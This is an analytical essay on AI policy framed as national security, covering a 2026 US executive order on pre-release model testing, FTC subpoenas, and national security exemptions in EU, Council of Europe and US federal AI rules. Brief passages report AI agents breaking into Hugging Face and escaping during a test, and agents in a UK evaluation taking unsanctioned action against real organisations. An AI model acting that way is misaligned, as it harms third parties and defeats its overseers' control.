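For its first year or so, the Trump administration often described AI as a contest with China, but it did not make defence against AI hackers a high priority. Axios noted that Trump had significantly cut the budget and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

The technology changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model and a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Axios wrote that Mythos had "spooked the government". Britain's AISI reported that Mythos was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish.

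On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarks and voluntary early government access to frontier AI models. Law firms disagree about how much this changed policy. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes a notable shift from a hands-off policy towards concern about safety and security. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) also stresses continuity, because Trump repeated that excessive regulation must not stifle innovation.

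The drafting of the executive order shows how far the security argument could prevail over industry's wishes. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days. Little else changed. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the final text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22.

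The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. According to Axios, the draft's 90 days ran until a model's public release. The signed order's 30 days end earlier, when a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners then test the model for two months, the government will still have 90 days of access before public release. But BGR describes both periods as access before release to partners, which would mean the government gave up two months.

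The order keeps participation voluntary and rules out licensing, but WilmerHale expects that some of the order's terms may later appear in government contracts. That would give companies that sell to the federal government a strong reason to comply.

The order also moved authority away from the civilian institute. The standards agency, CAISI's parent, is only consulted on the design of the tests, and BGR reports that the White House added this role after the May draft. The Federal Register text names several officials for the NSA's director to consult when deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and none of them are from the Commerce Department. WilmerHale notes that Commerce already had voluntary testing arrangements with leading developers, and that the order adds classified evaluation on top of these.

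The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritise cases under laws that include those on identity fraud and wire fraud, but only where a criminal uses AI in connection with breaking into a computer. This would not cover a scammer who simply phones a pensioner using a clone of their grandson's voice, because no computer has been broken into. The order most benefits victims whose losses begin with a hack, although it also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences.

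### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the government was still designing the framework, which was due on August 1. A finished version might not have helped, because it would have had developers share a model shortly before releasing it to partners, and the agents escaped during one of OpenAI's own tests.

Officials therefore used other measures. The "kill switch" bill in Congress treats the problem as an emergency, while California's lawsuit treats it as a matter of business practices and public nuisance. The facts of the break-in thus did not determine which frame officials would use.

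Britain's institute faced a similar problem in its own tests. That summer AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It then tightened the security of its testing systems, studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and ran simulations to see whether an OpenAI model would do the same. Although AISI has "security" in its name, it was working on a risk with no human adversary. The name seems to limit its work less than the Center for AI Policy had feared in 2025, at least when a malfunctioning model behaves like a hacker. A model that quietly gave bad medical advice might not get the same attention.

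### Consumers and voters

The American government treated AI as a consumer protection issue as well as a national security one. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

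The commission used its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. That power covers a company that promises customers a safe product and then loses control of it. A consumer agency can therefore investigate the kind of failure people associate with catastrophe, just as a security institute can study loneliness. But subpoenas only seek evidence, and an investigation that ends without penalties would show attention to a risk but little legal force.

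Candidates in the November midterm elections also emphasised harms outside the security frame. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Campaigns are a good guide to what politicians think ordinary people care about, but AI did not seem to sway many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's analysis.

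Different audiences may explain the contrast with the June order. An executive order on classified testing requires the agreement of the president, a few agencies and the participating companies, while a candidate needs votes from thousands of people who may never think about software flaws but get an electricity bill every month. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, so the campaign's concerns may have more influence on new laws than they had on the order.

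### Comparing the explanations

Party politics best explains the events of January 2025 in Washington, because Trump kept a campaign promise on his first day. It may also explain some of what happened in Britain. In the week that Britain renamed its AI institute, it and the United States both refused to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* points out that JD Vance, the US vice president, criticised AI safety efforts there. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the renaming as part of a move towards American priorities.

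The announcement's mention of freedom of speech supports that reading. Nobody had asked the institute to work on the subject, so it was odd for Kyle's department to say that it wouldn't. Vance attacked European restrictions on speech at the same Munich conference on the same day, and a British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to distance itself from anything that sounded like censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, however. The British government said it didn't sign the Paris statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The institute had also stopped publishing on bias while Joe Biden was still president. A wish to please the Trump administration would therefore explain the wording of the announcement better than it would explain the institute's work.

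A change in what AI models could do best explains the June 2026 order. The president had used much the same language of national security and global dominance since January 2025, and during that time his administration cut the agency that defends civilian networks. Then models appeared that could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, and within months he signed an order on the problem.

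The growing capability of AI models explains less about the British case. Better models were a good reason to do more work on weapons and hacking, as Kyle wrote to Onwurah, but they didn't justify excluding bias from the institute's work, because its own experiment had found that stereotypes persisted in newer image models. The institute might have needed to move staff from bias to weapons and hacking, but Kyle didn't say so.

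Kyle relied instead on a division of labour. This is sensible in principle, because intelligence specialists have no special insight into unfair hiring and equality regulators can't safely test whether a model will design a nerve agent. But it protects work on both subjects only if both sides have staff and money. Of the two British programmes Kyle named, one closed within weeks and the other had already moved to a unit for promoting AI. The American division looks stronger after the subpoenas, although the Federal Trade Commission began its investigation only that summer and reportedly asked about incidents that had already happened.

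The security frame most clearly influenced who did the work and which harms they included. After Mythos, the White House gave the main decision to the NSA and classified the benchmarks, although CAISI was already openly testing models for cyber risks and could have been put in charge. Britain created a new team for the harm that involved criminals and excluded the one that did not. The security frame may not explain the White House's choices, however. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, so a president who cared only about competence might also have chosen it. There was also a practical reason to classify the benchmarks, since test questions lose their value once developers can train a model on the answers.

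Both governments turned towards security while AI was advancing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the national security framing from the effect of the danger itself. The closest thing to a test is the period between Trump's return to office and the arrival of Mythos, when there was much talk of national security but the models were less alarming. Cyber defence lost money and staff in those months.

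## National security exemptions in AI law

Governments can also use a security frame to keep their own systems out of ordinary oversight. If face recognition software mistakes a traveller for a wanted man, the traveller suffers much the same harm whether the police or an intelligence service ran the search. But under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can check the police search and not the one run by the intelligence service. Secrecy already makes security systems hard for outsiders to examine, and legal exemptions also remove duties to assess or report on them.

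### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces Article 2(3), which exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, whatever kind of organisation uses it. A private contractor that runs cameras for an intelligence service is therefore exempt, but a defence ministry that uses AI for something unrelated to defence or security is not.

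Recital 24, an explanatory note in the EU AI Act, covers systems used for both national security and other purposes. A company that sells the same system to the police and an intelligence service must meet the Act's requirements, but the intelligence service's use of the system remains exempt. An agency that uses a system built for national security for policing, even temporarily, must make sure the system complies with the Act.

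The Act does not define national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice described it as protecting the essential functions of the state, which includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cites other rulings that exclude road safety and the administration of justice from national security.

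### One face recognition system, three users

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list, and three agencies install it at the same airport.

The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places such as an airport arrivals hall, with some exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions can cover a search for a kidnapped child but not for a shoplifter. National law must also permit the search, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve it in advance. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and notify two regulators of each use.

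If the police search yesterday's recordings instead, the ban doesn't apply, but the Act treats the system as "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the police must get authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions, and must document each search and report annually. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

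The ban on live biometric scanning doesn't apply when a border agency scans travellers at passport control, because the European Commission's guidelines treat an airport's common areas as public, but not the area where officers check passports. A system that identifies people as they walk past is still high-risk. A gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not, because the Commission's *Biometrics* excludes systems that only verify identity.

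An intelligence service may want to scan a whole airport to gather intelligence. The European Commission's guidelines give a nearly identical example and place it outside the EU AI Act, even if a private company does the scanning.

| | Police, arrivals hall | Border agency, passport control | Intelligence service, whole airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scanning | Banned, with exceptions | Outside the ban | Outside the Act |
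| Approval the Act requires for live scanning | Judge or independent authority | None | None |
| Notice of each live use | To two regulators | None | None |
| High-risk duties for the user | From December 2027 | From December 2027 | None |
| High-risk duties for the supplier | From December 2027 | From December 2027 | Only if it also sells the system for other purposes |

Until December 2027, the Act restricts face recognition at passport control little more than it restricts an intelligence service. The clearest difference until then is that data protection law applies to the border agency but only partly to national security work.

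### Where the line is unclear

Terrorism appears both in the Act's exceptions for police and in the Court of Justice's definition of national security. The digital rights group CDT Europe (2024) warned that police looking for a terrorism suspect at a large event could avoid the Act's restrictions by citing national security. The Commission rejected this reading in later guidelines, on the grounds that preventing threats to public security is police work, which the Act covers. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can settle the question.

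The Court has tried to separate national security from public security by the kind of threat. A threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, while ordinary public security deals with general and permanent risks. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou objects that a company can't apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

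Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exemption conflicts with a 2020 ruling, in which the Court limited the national security exception to activities that governments carry out without private companies. The Act exempts private companies too. If Vogiatzoglou is right, an intelligence service that gets passenger photos from an airline may be exempt from the AI Act but still have to obey EU data protection law. A future case could also narrow the exemption.

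Agencies also share results from AI systems. Frontex (2024), the EU's border agency, asked in June 2024 whether it could use data that a member state had produced with an exempt AI system, and whether it would need a risk assessment first. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act covers Frontex, but that doesn't settle how Frontex should treat a match from a system it may not be allowed to inspect. An exempt agency could pass a wrong match to a regulated one, and an officer there might stop the traveller without knowing how reliable the match was.

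### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an international convention on AI in May 2024. Under Article 3(2), governments need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. This exemption is broader than the EU's, because an activity can be related to national security without serving it exclusively. A separate clause excludes national defence altogether.

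Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any type of entity. The exemption is broad, but "blanket" overstates it. It was written on the understanding that governments would still follow international human rights law and respect their democratic institutions, and a government can choose to apply the convention to its security agencies.

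The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, and has no general exclusion for national security. In Glukhin v Russia, a case the Commission's guidelines mention, the European Court of Human Rights found face recognition "highly intrusive" and its use to identify a protester disproportionate, since the protest had not put public order or transport at risk. That case concerned policing, and judges may give an intelligence service more freedom. People also have to know about a search to challenge it, and they are much less likely to know when an intelligence service carries it out.

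According to EU Monitor, the Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU join the convention and implement it mainly through the AI Act. Because both the convention and the Act exempt national security, joining on these terms would not fill the gap that the Act leaves.

### US federal agencies

In the United States, the main rules for the government's own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Its 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is addressed to all executive agencies and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's health or safety. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, an agency that waives one of these practices must say so publicly and explain why.

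The memo exempts AI in a "national security system", as the law firm Wiley notes in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Federal law defines this as a computer system that an agency or its contractor uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handles classified information. Routine business software, such as payroll, generally doesn't count. A companion memo on buying AI has the same exemption.

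Agencies must also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to include a use if they are unsure whether it belongs, but excludes national security systems and all AI used within the intelligence community. The inventories therefore leave out many of the most sensitive systems in national security, even though federal AI documents mention that sector more than any other.

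The American exemption depends mostly on the computer system, while the European one depends on how it is used. If an official used a face search tool on a classified network to investigate an office theft, the EU's rules would apply because they would treat this as policing. The American memo would apparently still exempt the tool because it would be part of a national security system. Such systems remain subject to the Constitution, surveillance laws, and oversight by congressional committees and inspectors general, but little of that oversight was designed to measure how often an AI system makes mistakes.

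### Should security agencies be exempt?

The legal case for exemption is strongest in the EU, where the treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states. The EU's exemption partly reflects this limit on its powers, so it doesn't show that lawmakers thought errors by intelligence services mattered less. The same argument doesn't apply to the White House, which can give orders to its own security agencies. It also doesn't explain why governments that accept human rights law for their intelligence services wanted an exemption from the AI convention.

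Governments in any country can cite secrecy as a reason for national security exemptions. If an intelligence service had to announce which stations it was watching, its targets would use other ones. But a service can report to a regulator without making the information public. The AI Act already keeps sensitive operational details out of the Commission's annual reports on live face recognition by police. A similar report on intelligence services could give the number of searches and wrong matches without naming a place or a suspect. The need for secrecy is therefore a better argument for confidential reporting than for no reporting.

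Defenders also say that courts and parliaments already supervise intelligence services under separate laws, but the quality of that supervision varies by country. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report on Britain, finds that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main British surveillance law, has serious gaps on AI. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance, and because the agencies disclose so little, it can say only that they are "likely" using AI for tasks such as profiling. Its concern about the law is still reasonable, because a judge who approves the collection of data may never be asked about the accuracy of the software that later sorts through it.

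Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when a system scans a crowd. Suppose an airport scans 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on a watch list. If the software finds all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it produces about 100 false matches, and more than 90% of its alerts are wrong. When police use the system, some of these errors may come out in court or in a regulator's files, but a traveller wrongly flagged by an intelligence service may be questioned at every border for years without learning why.

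Vogiatzoglou thinks the EU exemption may matter less in practice than critics fear, because intelligence services often depend on commercial suppliers, and few companies will want to build one version that complies with the Act for the police and a separate one for security agencies. This is plausible for design requirements such as accuracy. But approval and reporting are duties of the user, so an intelligence service can buy the compliant version and still search for anyone without getting approval or telling a regulator.

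Security agencies also adopt commercial technology that the public already knows as an ordinary product. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. The same model may therefore be subject to strict rules when a welfare office uses it but exempt when it is part of a military intelligence system.

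### How governments have used the exemptions

Nobody outside government can count how often agencies rely on these exemptions. The AI Act does not require governments to announce when they use Article 2(3), and the American inventories omit exempt systems without listing how many there are. There is also no public record of the exempt systems' error rates. The lack of known abuses is therefore weak evidence either that the exemptions are harmless or that abuse is common.

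Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation which found that France led a campaign by several member states for loopholes and national security exemptions in the EU's AI Act. This lobbying suggests that these governments expected the ordinary rules to restrict something they wanted to do, though it doesn't prove that they intended to misuse the exemptions.

Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone, as a precedent for governments making broad national security claims to avoid EU oversight. Its targets in Europe included journalists and opposition politicians. The case shows that governments have stretched the term "national security" when few outsiders could check their claims, although Pegasus is not an AI system in the relevant sense.

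In November 2024, 17 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it would stop governments from doing the same with face recognition (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024, *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act*). They were particularly concerned about cameras around schools that look for people behaving suspiciously, and asked whether national security could justify them, given that most of the people scanned would be children.

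The best-known European disputes since then have involved policing. In 2025 Hungary let its police use face recognition for all infractions, including jaywalking and attending a banned Pride march, according to EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. Previously they could use it only for offences that carried a custodial sentence. heise online's *Pride parades* reports that parliament passed the change as part of a child protection law. The Commission said the change's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used face recognition live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

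More recently, the EU warned in July 2026 that Italy's plans to monitor citizens with AI went against the Act, according to Magenta (2026) in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*. McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had switched on live face recognition by October 1.

Hungary's law shows that a government can expand surveillance without invoking national security. The law concerned the police, so narrowing the national security exemption in Article 2(3) of the AI Act would not have prevented it. But because the Act covers the police, the Commission could at least ask which kind of search they planned to run. If an intelligence service had scanned the same march for national security purposes, the Act would have given the Commission no grounds to ask.
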